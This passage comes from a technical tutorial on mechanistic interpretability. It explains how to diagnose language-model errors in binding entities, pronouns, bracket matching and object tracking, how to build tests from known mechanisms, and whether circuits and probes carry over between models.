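W is the projection onto the grid's directions, j is the old coordinate, and α sets the strength. The logit of the original answer fell, and that of the neighbouring cell's answer rose. The change was gradual, and some cells overlapped too much to tell apart in a two-dimensional view. A small displacement on the grid could therefore also produce a neighbour's answer.

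Karen's list has only one relation, so the grid reduces to a line and makes much the same predictions as the positional mechanism. The two accounts predict different errors when each customer has several facts of the same type, such as a birthplace, a home city and a delivery city. When asked where Karen lives, a model with a displaced entity coordinate should name Louis's home city, and one with a displaced relation coordinate should name Karen's birthplace or delivery city. A blurred customer position explains only the first error.

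We can also use the grid to guess which of Karen's facts the model is most likely to confuse. Dai and colleagues found that relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", had similar representations on the grid, while "hates being" was further from both. Mixing up a billing address and a delivery address would fit this pattern.

But this account has weaker support than the mixture of mechanisms as an explanation for the shop's actual complaint. Dai and colleagues avoided direct questions because the model could answer them by matching the wording. Instead, they gave one solved example and asked for the matching fact about another person. The shop's question is direct, so the model may be using the shortcuts that they designed their test to exclude. Their test also used three entities, far fewer than the shop's 20 customers. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms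 may operate alongside the grid, and they didn't measure how much each contributes.

Reading the coordinates can still be useful. In one test with Tulu-2-13B, a text indicated the genders of a nurse and a CEO indirectly, through the countries they lived in. When the facts went against the stereotype, the coordinates linked the gender to the right person 94% of the time, while the model answered correctly only about 56% of the time when asked directly. Feng and colleagues had already found a similar gap with their own method.

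### The wrong pronoun

Stereotypes are one of three possible causes when a model picks the wrong pronoun. Suppose a plumber says they are running late, a tenant says she has taken the day off, and the model has to fill in the blank in "The plumber said that ___ would arrive at noon." The text supports "they". A model that picks "she" may be repeating the most recent pronoun, while "he" suggests that it is following the stereotype for plumbers.

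In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on texts like this. The models had to choose between "he", "she" and "they" (or their inflected forms). Mentioning a second person lowered accuracy from 90% to 49% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 93% to 82% in Qwen2.5-72B. An earlier study of the same task found that people make almost no errors.

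They tested three mechanisms. *Group binding* retrieves the pronoun that the text ties to the occupation, *recency* repeats the last pronoun, and *stereotype* uses the pronoun that the model associates with the occupation by default. In six of the models, they looked for each mechanism using *distributed alignment search*. This method rotates the residual stream into new coordinates, replaces some of those coordinates with values from a second run, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation and the number of coordinates replaced until the swap changes the pronoun as expected under that mechanism.

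At the best layer for each mechanism, the swaps gave the predicted pronoun in 60% to 100% of cases. But the training looks for coordinates that produce this result, so a high score shows that they can control the answer, though not that the model normally uses them. The paper also gives conflicting layers for OLMo-2-7B, so an engineer should run a new search for the layers.

Trinley and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in a formula much like the one for lists:

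logit(a) = w_G · 1{a = g} + w_R[r] · 1{a = r} + w_S[s] · 1{a = s}

Here a is a candidate pronoun, and g, r and s are the pronouns that group binding, recency and stereotype predict. The paper reports that the combination accounts for 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour. These figures are Jensen–Shannon similarities, not shares of answers predicted correctly, and a high similarity is easy to get with only three pronouns. If the model gives "he", "she" and "they" probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the formula gives 30%, 60% and 10%, they favour different pronouns but still score 0.93.

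Simpler versions of the formula often did nearly as well. In OLMo-2-32B, group binding alone scored 0.980, compared with 0.991 for all three mechanisms together. In OLMo-2-13B, leaving out group binding raised the score from 0.953 to 0.975. The clearest evidence for recency and stereotype came from Qwen2.5-7B, where the score fell from 0.915 to 0.700 without them. Overall, these two mechanisms contributed more than group binding, but the full formula's high scores are weak evidence that these three mechanisms are the right ones.

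A plain preference for one pronoun is another possible cause. When the text mentioned a second person, Llama-3.1-8B got 97% of the "they" cases right, but 33% of the "he" cases and 24% of the "she" cases. OLMo-2-7B got 99% right for "he" and 5% for "they", although its default for most occupations was "she". The formula has separate recency and stereotype weights for each pronoun, so those weights may partly reflect this preference.

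The experiments on attention heads are more useful for debugging. Trinley and colleagues looked for heads that copy the occupation and its pronoun as a unit, and heads that repeat the last pronoun. They found these heads by reordering the sentences and patching one head at a time, then switched off the top heads on 50 new examples.

A few heads often carried the unit. Switching off 11 of them lowered OLMo-2-1B's accuracy from 94% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception: its accuracy fell 4 points either way. The heads that repeat the last pronoun were usually more numerous and had smaller effects. But in Qwen2.5-7B, switching off one of them raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off 21 raised it from 48% to 76%, a gain of 28 points, though the paper also gives this gain as 40 points.

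These two increases are good evidence that the two copying routes compete and repetition can override a correct link. Group binding and stereotypes appear to share the unit-copying route, which would explain why distributed alignment search found overlapping coordinates for them. So switching off the unit-copying heads can't distinguish a stereotype from a correct link.

Changing the wording of the text can help separate the possible causes. The engineer can change the tenant's pronoun and see whether the error changes with it, which would point to recency. If changing the occupation changes the error instead, the cause is probably a stereotype. If neither change affects the error, the model may just prefer one pronoun. Measuring the model's default pronoun for each occupation first is useful because it differs between models. For "engineer", the default was "he" in Llama-3.1-8B, "they" in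 Llama-3.1-70B and "she" in OLMo-2-7B.

The final check for recency is to switch off the repeating heads on new texts. Trinley and colleagues did this by setting the heads' output to zero, but replacing it with its average over many texts would be safer.

### Reliable components outvoted by others

An error can come from many components that each add a little to the wrong answer, rather than from a single rival mechanism. The best-documented case is bracket matching, where a model has to connect the end of a line of code to the brackets still open. After `print(str(str(454`, for example, it should write three closing brackets.

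In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave seven models prompts that needed one to four closing brackets. Each model has a single token for each answer. All seven were right at least 99% of the time when the answer was one or two brackets, but not when it was three or four.

| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 medium | 93% | 0% |
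| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7B | 100% | 1% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 83% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 98% | 87% |

They applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and selected MLP neurons, and checked which of the four tokens each one favoured. A head that always favours four brackets would be right on every four-bracket prompt and wrong on the others, so they counted a component as sound only if it was right at least 70% of the time on two or more of the four kinds of prompt. Only 7 of CodeLlama-7B's 1,024 heads met this standard. One of them was right almost every time on all four kinds, better than the full model's average of 96%.

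GPT-2 XL gives the clearest evidence of outvoting. One of its heads, which attends to a bracket that still needs closing, favoured the right token on more than 70% of the prompts in each of the one-, two- and three-bracket sets, but the full model got every three-bracket prompt wrong. The head can't have been favouring the same token every time, because the right token depends on the number of brackets.

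Most components were much less selective. A neuron in CodeLlama-7B, for instance, raises the scores for three and four brackets together. Rai and colleagues conclude that the model's answer is the sum of many such noisy contributions, and that errors occur when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones.

Their repair method, RASteer, follows from this. It ranks the heads, first by how many kinds of prompt they handle and then by how well they pick out the right token (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall). It then multiplies the output of the top heads by a factor α between 1.1 and 2.0, which they choose on separate prompts:

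new output of head c = α × old output of head c

In GPT-2 XL, amplifying five heads raised accuracy on three-bracket prompts from 0% to 100%. Amplifying the top 60 heads brought all the models to about 100% on every kind of prompt, except GPT-2 small on four-bracket prompts. Rai and colleagues could not explain that failure, because GPT-2 small's heads looked about as reliable as those of GPT-2 medium, where amplification worked.

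Amplifying 20 heads did little harm to general coding. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, CodeLlama-7B solved one problem fewer, Pythia-6.9B one more and Llama2-7B nine more. The gains in arithmetic were uneven. Accuracy on multiplication rose from 14% to 35% for Pythia-6.9B and from 74% to 80% for Llama3-8B, but GPT-2 XL still got every addition and subtraction problem wrong.

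Rai and colleagues warn that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate the benefits. A successful repair is also limited evidence about the cause. In Pythia-6.9B, they brought accuracy to about 100% by amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads. If either set is enough, the repair can't show which heads the model normally depends on.

For Karen, the engineer could split the logit difference (LD) into contributions from each component. Suppose the heads that favour the right product on many other lists add 1.1 to LD, and everything else adds −2.0, for a total of −0.9. Multiplying those heads' outputs by 1.9 would bring LD to about 0.1, just enough to change the answer. The model's final rescaling makes such sums approximate, so the engineer has to run the model with the change to be sure.

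This diagnosis applies only if some heads favour "lamp" when the model fails. It fits poorly with the 21 errors that restoring the last "Karen" repaired, because a bad pointer would lead the retrieving heads to "clock", and amplifying those heads would make the error worse. The 7 errors that neither patch repaired are better candidates. The engineer should choose the heads on one set of lists, amplify them on another, and compare the result with amplifying the same number of randomly chosen heads.

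### Signs, causes and tests

The table pairs each outward sign with a candidate cause and a test that could also count against it.

| Outward sign | Candidate cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from nearby lines, mostly for the middle of a long list | Slipped position signal and a weak lexical term | Copy the failing run's last-token activation into a different list. The answer should come from the same wrong line number. |
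| The next line's answer much more often than the previous line's | A match with the previous-entity slot (speculative) | Copy the activation at the wrong answer from a run with another name on the line above. The error should weaken. |
| Another fact about the same person | Displaced relation coordinate on the grid | Shift the relation coordinate back by the measured difference. The right fact should return. |
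| The most recent pronoun | Recency | Change the other person's pronoun. The error should follow it, and switching off the repeating heads should reduce it. |
| The model's default pronoun for the occupation | Stereotype | Change only the occupation, to one with a different default. The error should change with it. |
| The same pronoun whatever the text says | General preference for that pronoun | Change both the occupation and the other person's pronoun. The error should stay. |
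| A wrong answer while some reliable heads favour the right one | Unreliable components outvote reliable ones | Amplify heads chosen on other prompts. Accuracy should rise on new prompts, and random heads should not have the same effect. |

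## Predicting failures that tests have missed

Every cause in the table explains errors that someone had already noticed. Almost any explanation can be made to fit a known error, so an explanation is more credible when it predicts errors that nobody has looked for, because that prediction could be wrong.

The clearest example is *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, by Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They worked out how models handle the removal of an object from a box, used this to design three tests that the existing benchmark lacked, and ran them on two models. Five of the six results roughly matched their predictions.

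### Gathering the facts only when asked

The texts put objects in seven boxes and then change the contents. Cut down to three boxes, one might look like this:

```
The cup is in Box 0, the coin is in Box 1, the bell and the jar are in Box 2.
Put the scarf into Box 1. Remove the jar from Box 2. Box 1 contains the
```

The model should go on to list the coin and the scarf. To find out whether it keeps a running record of every box or waits for the question, Tang and colleagues trained three sets of probes on the residual stream at the last token, "the", with one probe in each set for each of the dataset's 100 objects:

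- *Global* probes predicted which box held the object, if any.
- *Local* probes predicted whether the object was in the box in the question.
- *Mention* probes predicted whether the text had mentioned the object at all.

In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 30% accuracy on objects that the text mentioned, compared with about 12% for guessing. The local probes reached nearly 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. The mention probes also did well, so the last token carries some information about the other objects, but that information isn't sorted by box.

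The 90% figure overstates how well the local probes worked. They found 63% of the objects in the box, and only 57% of the objects they predicted to be there were. But they did better than similar probes at the box numbers in earlier sentences, which scored 29% and 13% on the same measures. The box's earlier contents were no easier to read in earlier layers than its final contents, so the model didn't seem to work through the changes one at a time from layer to layer.

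A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in another form, so the low global score doesn't prove that the model keeps no running record. But the score is consistent with the box-swap circuit that Oh and Demberg found, which also operates only once the question appears.

### A tag that ignores the box

If the model keeps no record to update, "Remove the jar from Box 2" must have some other effect that later stops the model from saying "jar". Tang and colleagues first compared texts with and without such a sentence. Adding it raised the logits of most objects in the text but raised the removed object's logit less, so the removed object fell in the ranking. This effect also appeared, but was weaker, when the sentence removed an object from a box that the question didn't ask about.

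They then trained 700 probes, one for each box-object pair, to tell whether the object was in the box, absent, or removed from it. The probes could detect a "remove" tag at both "jar" and "2", and did so somewhat better at "2".

To see which copy the model used, they erased what the probe could read, in one layer at a time:

h_new = h − P h

P projects the activation h onto the directions in the probe's weights. The experiment covered 100 removals that the model had handled correctly. Erasing the tag at "jar" in an early layer made the model list the jar again, usually along with the box's other objects. The tag was easier to read at "2", but erasing it there didn't bring the jar back, even in several layers at once, so the model made no use of the tag at that token.

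The location matters because the model processes "jar" before "from Box 2", so a tag at "jar" can record that the sentence removes the jar but not which box the sentence names. If the model relies on that tag, it should leave the jar out of its answer whichever box the sentence names.

The existing benchmark could not have revealed this failure. Each object is in only one box and is only ever removed from that box, so a model that wrongly removes an object from every box still always gives the right answer.

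### Three forecasts and their results

Tang and colleagues looked for texts where striking the object from every box gives a wrong answer, and found three kinds:

- **Wrong box.** The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- **Same object twice.** Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0. Box 3 should still contain a pill.
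- **Object put back.** The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

In each case, the prediction is that the model will leave out the object. They wrote 300 texts of each kind. The table shows how often the model left out the object, and in what share of those failures erasing the tag made the model include it.

| Test | CodeLlama-13B: failed | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: failed | Repaired |
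|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Same object twice | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Object put back | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The forecast for objects put back was wrong for the larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. That model has the tag, and erasing it at the object token works there too. But the forecast also assumed that a later "Put the peach in Box 0" can't override the tag. None of the earlier experiments had tested that assumption, and it evidently doesn't hold in the larger model.

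The highest failure rates come from the least convincing test. Someone who reads "Remove the hat from Box 0" when the only hat is in Box 3 might reasonably think the writer got the box number wrong and the hat is gone. The test with two pills has no such ambiguity, so its failure rates of 56% and 27% are better evidence of a real fault.

CodeLlama-13B also leaves objects out for other reasons. When a text added an object to a box and removed nothing, the model often listed either the old contents or the new object but rarely both, and its full answer was right only about 19% of the time. Some of the 62% would therefore have happened without any removal. A control could put a new object in Box 0 instead of the peach, but Tang and colleagues don't report one.

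Wang and colleagues included a control in a similar test on GPT-2 small. The circuit they identified finds the right name by discarding the one that occurs twice, so repeating the right name as well should cause errors. When they added a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name, John, instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

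The repair figures partly make up for the missing control. If erasing the tag brings the object back, the tag was probably helping to keep it out. The figures come from whichever layer worked best, which inflates them, though probably not by much in the first row, where CodeLlama-13B failed about 252 times and the standard error is only 3 percentage points. The larger model's 50% on objects put back is uninformative because it is based on about three failures (1% of 300 texts). Tang and colleagues think the 24% is low because the model also has to apply the removal and the return in the right order. The repair figures also leave out any right answers that the same change would spoil, which matters if the change is to be used as a fix.

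The tag doesn't seem to explain the errors models were already making. On ordinary removals, it suppressed the removed object's logit about as much when CodeLlama-13B answered wrongly as when it answered correctly. An engineer who found the tag while investigating a complaint about removals would have discovered a new fault but would still need to find the cause of the reported errors.

### Deriving tests for the shop

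The shop's prompt might also include cancellations, such as "Cancel the lamp for Karen." The engineer can use the removal mechanism to design tests in five steps.

1. **State the mechanism as a rule that gives answers.** Here the rule is that a cancelled product disappears from every customer's order.
2. **Find inputs where this rule and the correct one disagree.** The correct rule removes the product only from the named customer's order. The two rules agree as long as all 20 customers have different products, so the engineer's script has to give two customers the same one.
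3. **Write down the forecast before running anything.** It should give the wrong answer to expect, a rough failure rate, and a similar input on which the model should succeed.
4. **Test the model's behaviour.** This needs only the outputs, so it also works on closed models.
5. **Add the cases to the regression suite,** the set of tests that the shop reruns whenever it changes the prompt or the model. Cases that the model passes belong there too, because the next model may fail them.

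Suppose Karen and Peter have both ordered a lamp, and the question is what Peter ordered. The right answer is "lamp" in every row.

| Text after the list | Forecast | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the lamp for Karen. | Another product | Main test |
| Cancel the desk for Paul. | Lamp | Control for the extra sentence |
| For Karen, cancel the lamp. | Lamp, or at least fewer errors | Test of the explanation |

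The third row follows from the location of the tag. When the customer's name comes first, the token "lamp" can hold information about whose lamp it is. Tang and colleagues didn't test this, because the object always came before the box in their texts. If the errors disappear with the new word order, that strongly supports the explanation, and the shop can fix the errors by keeping that order. If they don't, the model must be failing to use the customer's name for some other reason.

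The engineer should run these tests with the shop's real prompt, including its instructions and examples, because a failure rate measured without them may be far off. Tang and colleagues ran their tests as plain text for the model to continue. On texts with one change to the box in question, adding an instruction raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 29% to 75%, and also adding two worked examples raised it to 91%. In CodeLlama-13B, the prompt with examples also changed the pattern of suppression.

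### Would ordinary tests have found the same failures?

An imaginative tester could have written all three box tests without looking inside a model, and automatic methods might have found them too. *Metamorphic testing* compares a model's outputs on related inputs, so it can find errors even when the right answers are unknown. A tester states a relation, for example that paraphrasing a question shouldn't change the answer, and a program generates pairs of inputs to check it. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni describe a tool with 36 such relations in *LLMORPH* (2026). They used it for over 561,000 test runs on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports that the average failure rate was 18%, and as high as 80% for some relations.

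A suitable relation for the boxes would be that removing something from one box leaves the others unchanged. Whether this exposes the fault depends on how the program picks the object to remove. If it picks at random from all 100 objects and the box in the question holds one of them, only about 1 test in 100 will name that object. Even if the model fails 84% of those tests, the overall failure rate is under 1%, which is easy to dismiss as noise. A tester who knows the mechanism can name that object every time. The mechanism also suggests a cause, whereas *From Untestable to Testable* notes that a metamorphic failure doesn't point to one the way a failed software test points to a line of code.

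Whether explanations lead to better tests depends heavily on what those tests are compared with. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) tested small text classifiers. They estimated which word mattered most to a classifier's prediction, had a language model rewrite the text to weaken that word or add a misleading one, and discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural. The remaining rewrites produced 2.30 times as many verified failures as simple edits such as deleting a word.

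Most of that gain came from the rewriting. When the same language model weakened a randomly chosen word, the failure rate was 3.91%, compared with 4.63% for the most important word. When it added a misleading word, the rates, 2.67% and 2.76%, were not reliably different. Knowing which word matters is much less informative than knowing a mechanism, so these results are only weak evidence about the box tests, but random targets are the right comparison.

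A fair trial for the shop would compare three sets of tests, equal in size and written in the same style: one designed by someone who knows the mechanism, one by someone who knows only the task, and one generated at random by a script. A language model could also design the second set, and would be a demanding baseline. The engineer would then count the different kinds of confirmed failure in each set, because repeating one effective kind of test can produce a high failure rate. Knowing the mechanism helped if the first set exposes failures that the others miss, or if the engineer can use the mechanism to predict correctly which similar cases the model will get right. Tang and colleagues compared their tests only with the existing benchmark. Their study shows that the mechanism led them to the failures, but someone else might have found them just as quickly without it.

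### Forecasting errors on individual prompts

Predicting which individual prompts a model will get wrong is harder than predicting a kind of failure. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests a method for doing this, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and compares it directly with simpler ones. In the Mary-and-John task, the model has to work out whether the right name came first or second. The method copies the part of the activations that holds this information from a new prompt into several prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the answers to those prompts change as they should, the method predicts that the model will also get the new prompt right.

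When the names came from another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. The method separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence and 0.607 for an ordinary probe at the last token. It did best on eight of ten kinds of altered prompt. However, on unaltered multiple-choice exam questions, where researchers know little about the mechanism, its AUROC was 0.785, lower than the 0.810 for confidence. The method also needs several extra runs of the model for each prompt.

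A mechanism that explains a model's correct answers may still fail to predict its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested four circuits for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Each circuit matched the model's answer on at least 97.3% of the prompts the model got right, but reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the model's errors. The study then added omitted attention heads to Wang and colleagues' circuit at chosen positions, which raised the share of errors it reproduced on new prompts from 14% to 75%.

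Some of the added heads carried information about the object that John gives. When the study replaced this information with that for "snack", the enlarged circuit switched to the right name in 107 of 137 errors. This suggests testing the model by changing only the object in a prompt, which few people would think to do because the gift shouldn't affect who receives it. The study made the replacement inside the circuit, so this test still has to be tried on the full model.

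Predictions of failures in long reasoning are at a much earlier stage. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) set up a contest to predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad problem will still solve it after changes such as new numbers. On a sample of problems with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a simple probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes the mechanisms behind agents' failures in realistic settings as largely unknown. One difficulty is that an agent's errors build up over many steps, so the computation behind a failure may be spread across all of them.

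## Checking whether a finding holds in another model

Suppose the shop's engineer has traced Karen's error to a slipped position signal, and the shop then switches to a new model. The engineer still has the test lists, a short list of attention heads and a trained probe, all from the old model. Four things might carry over to the new model.

| What might carry over | In Karen's case | Test in the new model |
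|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model gives the next line's product for customers in the middle of the list | Run the same lists and compare the answers |
| Algorithm | The model finds the product by line position, and the position slips from line 11 to line 12 | Repeat the intervention that separated this explanation from its rivals |
| Components | Two heads at the last "Karen" carry the faulty signal | Patch those heads |
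| Trained tool | A probe reads "lamp" at the last token | Score the probe on the new model's errors |

Each row needs its own test, because two models can make the same mistake for different reasons or run the same algorithm on different heads. Head numbers can't be used to match heads across models, because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change the sum. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that this is true even of two models with the same design and training data. Even if the heads do match, the new model may represent the information along different directions, which the old probe would misread.

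### Before and after fine-tuning

A finding is most likely to hold in a new model when that model is a fine-tuned version of the old one. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. The texts in the study put one object in each of seven boxes and never move the objects afterwards. The model has to say what one box contains.

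Researchers used path patching to find a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B. They then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy with the 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% | 89% |
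| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored 1% or less, so the overlap isn't due to chance. But much of the improvement from arithmetic training lies outside the 72 heads. Prakash and colleagues also searched Goat-7B and FLoat-7B from scratch and found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72.

To find out which step had improved, they introduced *cross-model activation patching*. This runs two models on the same prompt x, instead of one model on two prompts, and copies the output of a head c from one model to the other:

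output of c in Llama-7B on x ← output of c in Goat-7B on x

They did this for one group of heads at a time. Copying the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, and copying the heads that pass on the object's position also helped substantially.

The larger gain, from copying the fetching heads, is weaker evidence because those heads write the object itself into the last token, so the copy may have just inserted Goat-7B's answer into Llama-7B. After the position heads were copied, Llama-7B's own later heads still had to turn the position into a word.

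An engineer could use the same method when an update makes a model worse. Suppose accuracy on the eleventh customer drops from 71% to 60%. The engineer takes lists that only the old version gets right and copies one group of heads at a time from the old version into the new one. If copying the position heads restores the answer "lamp", the update probably damaged the position signal. The engineer also needs to copy the same number of other heads from the same layers as a control, because copying any heads makes the new version more like the old one.

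A vector or probe from one model works directly in another only if both models encode information in nearly the same way, as a model and its fine-tuned version often do. Activations from Gemma and Llama generally differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the coordinates are unrelated.

### Across training and scale

Circuits can also change during a model's original training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training.

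Individual heads changed jobs. In Pythia-160M, one name mover head took up its role after about 4 billion tokens of training and dropped it at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. To check whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues calculated a score for each step of the Mary-and-John circuit:

share = effect of disabling the expected heads / effect of disabling all heads that could supply that step

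The share generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. It did not shift suddenly when heads changed roles, and it was also high in the larger models.

Some details differed. Pythia-160M had no duplicate token heads in its circuit, while larger Pythia models did. Negative name mover heads make the right name less likely in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they make the wrong name less likely, which helps. An engineer who had read only about GPT-2 small might have switched them off in Pythia to fix errors. All the models Tigges and colleagues studied came from one family trained on the same data, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

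Retraining a model can change what its heads attend to. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each head with the most similar one in the same layer of another copy. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of attention patterns was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream was more stable. Their largest model had 124 million parameters, and heads with similar attention patterns don't necessarily have the same function. Still, the result is a good reason to search the residual stream before looking for particular heads.

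The same contrast appears between fully trained models. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared 67 open models from 38 families. Attention went to largely the same tokens in a document across models (agreement of 0.87, where 1 is perfect), but agreement between the head profiles of different architectures was only 0.37.

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. They trained a matrix W that turns importance scores for the small model's components into scores for the large model's:

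predicted scores = small model's scores × W

Circuits predicted for Llama-3 3B from the 1B model scored 0.44 on average for tasks left out of the training, compared with 0.38 for scores computed directly in the 3B model and 0.25 for a random matrix. On the Mary-and-John task, though, the prediction scored 0.31, and scrambling the 1B model's scores still gave 0.28, so very little about that circuit seems to have carried over. Results were also weaker when the two models differed more in size and for Qwen-2.5.

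### Same strategy, different parts

The box-swap study by Oh and Demberg is the closest comparison of binding across model families. In all four models tested, they found evidence that the model keeps the original pairings unchanged and applies the swap only when retrieving the answer. Small circuits reproduced most of this behaviour. For example, Llama-3.1-8B was right 84% of the time with 40 of its 1,024 heads, compared with 99% for the full model and 38% for random heads.

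The heads that select the address find it in different ways across the models. Oh and Demberg shifted the binding signal from one pair to another in the heads' queries, in their keys, or in both. The table shows the resulting change in the log ratio of attention on the new pair to attention on the original pair.

| Model | Random shift | Query | Keys | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.28 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
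| Gemma-3-12B | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.10 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

In Gemma-2-9B, shifting either the query or the keys redirects attention, but shifting both cancels the effect, which indicates query-key matching. In the Llama models, shifting the query alone has almost no effect, and shifting both has about the same effect as shifting only the keys. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama carries the binding signal mainly in the keys.

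The Llama pattern appears in both Llama models, but the Gemma pattern depends heavily on one Gemma model. There, a change of 2.66 multiplies the ratio by about 14, while the change of 0.26 in Gemma-3-12B multiplies it by only 1.3. In Gemma-3-12B, the most-attended pair changed as intended in 4% of cases, compared with 8% for a random shift. Llama's heads must still use their queries, since every attention score is a dot product of a query and a key. The query may carry the signal in a form that an average difference between vectors doesn't capture, a limitation Oh and Demberg acknowledge.

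This difference determines where an engineer should intervene. An edit to the query that changes Gemma-2-9B's answer would probably leave Llama-3.1-8B's unchanged, and the engineer could easily conclude, incorrectly, that Llama uses a different strategy.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports larger differences on the Mary-and-John task. In three models with about a billion active parameters, Xu picked out heads by their attention patterns and switched off one type at a time. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

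| Heads switched off | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |

S-inhibition matters in all three models, although each seems to depend most on a different type of head. In OLMoE, switching off the S-inhibition heads didn't change accuracy but cut the average logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. In Pythia, switching off the name movers and S-inhibition heads together changed it from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name then had the higher logit on average. Choosing heads by where they attend can also miss heads that affect the answer, so some of the differences between models may come from how the heads were chosen.

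### Moving a probe or a steering vector

A probe trained on one model sometimes works well on models built directly from it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models built from the same bases. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUROC on the main test set changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A probe can still separate two widely spaced classes after such a rotation, but one that has to pick one product out of 20 would probably tolerate less.

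Between families, a probe needs a translation. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 ordinary sentences through both models and fitted the rotation R that brings the two sets of activations closest together:

minimise Σᵢ ‖R aᵢ − bᵢ‖²

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the old and new models' activations for sentence i, each with that model's average activation subtracted. A probe with direction w in the old model has direction R w in the new one. Across 30 pairs drawn from six models, the translated probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance performance at detecting properties of the prompt, such as whether a request was unsafe.

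They did worse at predicting what the model itself would do. For predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 with one type of probe and from 0.82 to 0.62 with another, partly because the two models change their answers on different prompts. By analogy, a probe for Karen's product might still work after translation, but the engineer should not trust a translated probe that was trained to predict the old model's mistakes. Alpman and Altun did not test binding, and they recommend retraining whenever the labelled texts are available. The engineer should retrain, because the shop's script produces labelled lists automatically.

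Steering vectors are harder to move, because the new model's later layers have to respond to them. Outside binding, the results are mixed:

- *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped vectors that improve mathematics between base, chat and mathematics versions of the same model. Most swaps kept some of the gain.
- *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that set the language of the response between Gemma-2 2B and 9B. They worked well for some languages and poorly for others.
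- *VERS* (2026) mapped a direction that reduces expressions of doubt from Qwen3-1.7B to larger Qwen3 models. It worked at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters, with the strength tuned for each model.

*VERS* also applied the small model's natural language autoencoder to the larger models, where it recovered only 33% to 39% of the variance in activations, compared with 63% in the small model. When Ravulapalli and colleagues steered models at a fixed site, they repaired few binding failures outside the Pythia family.

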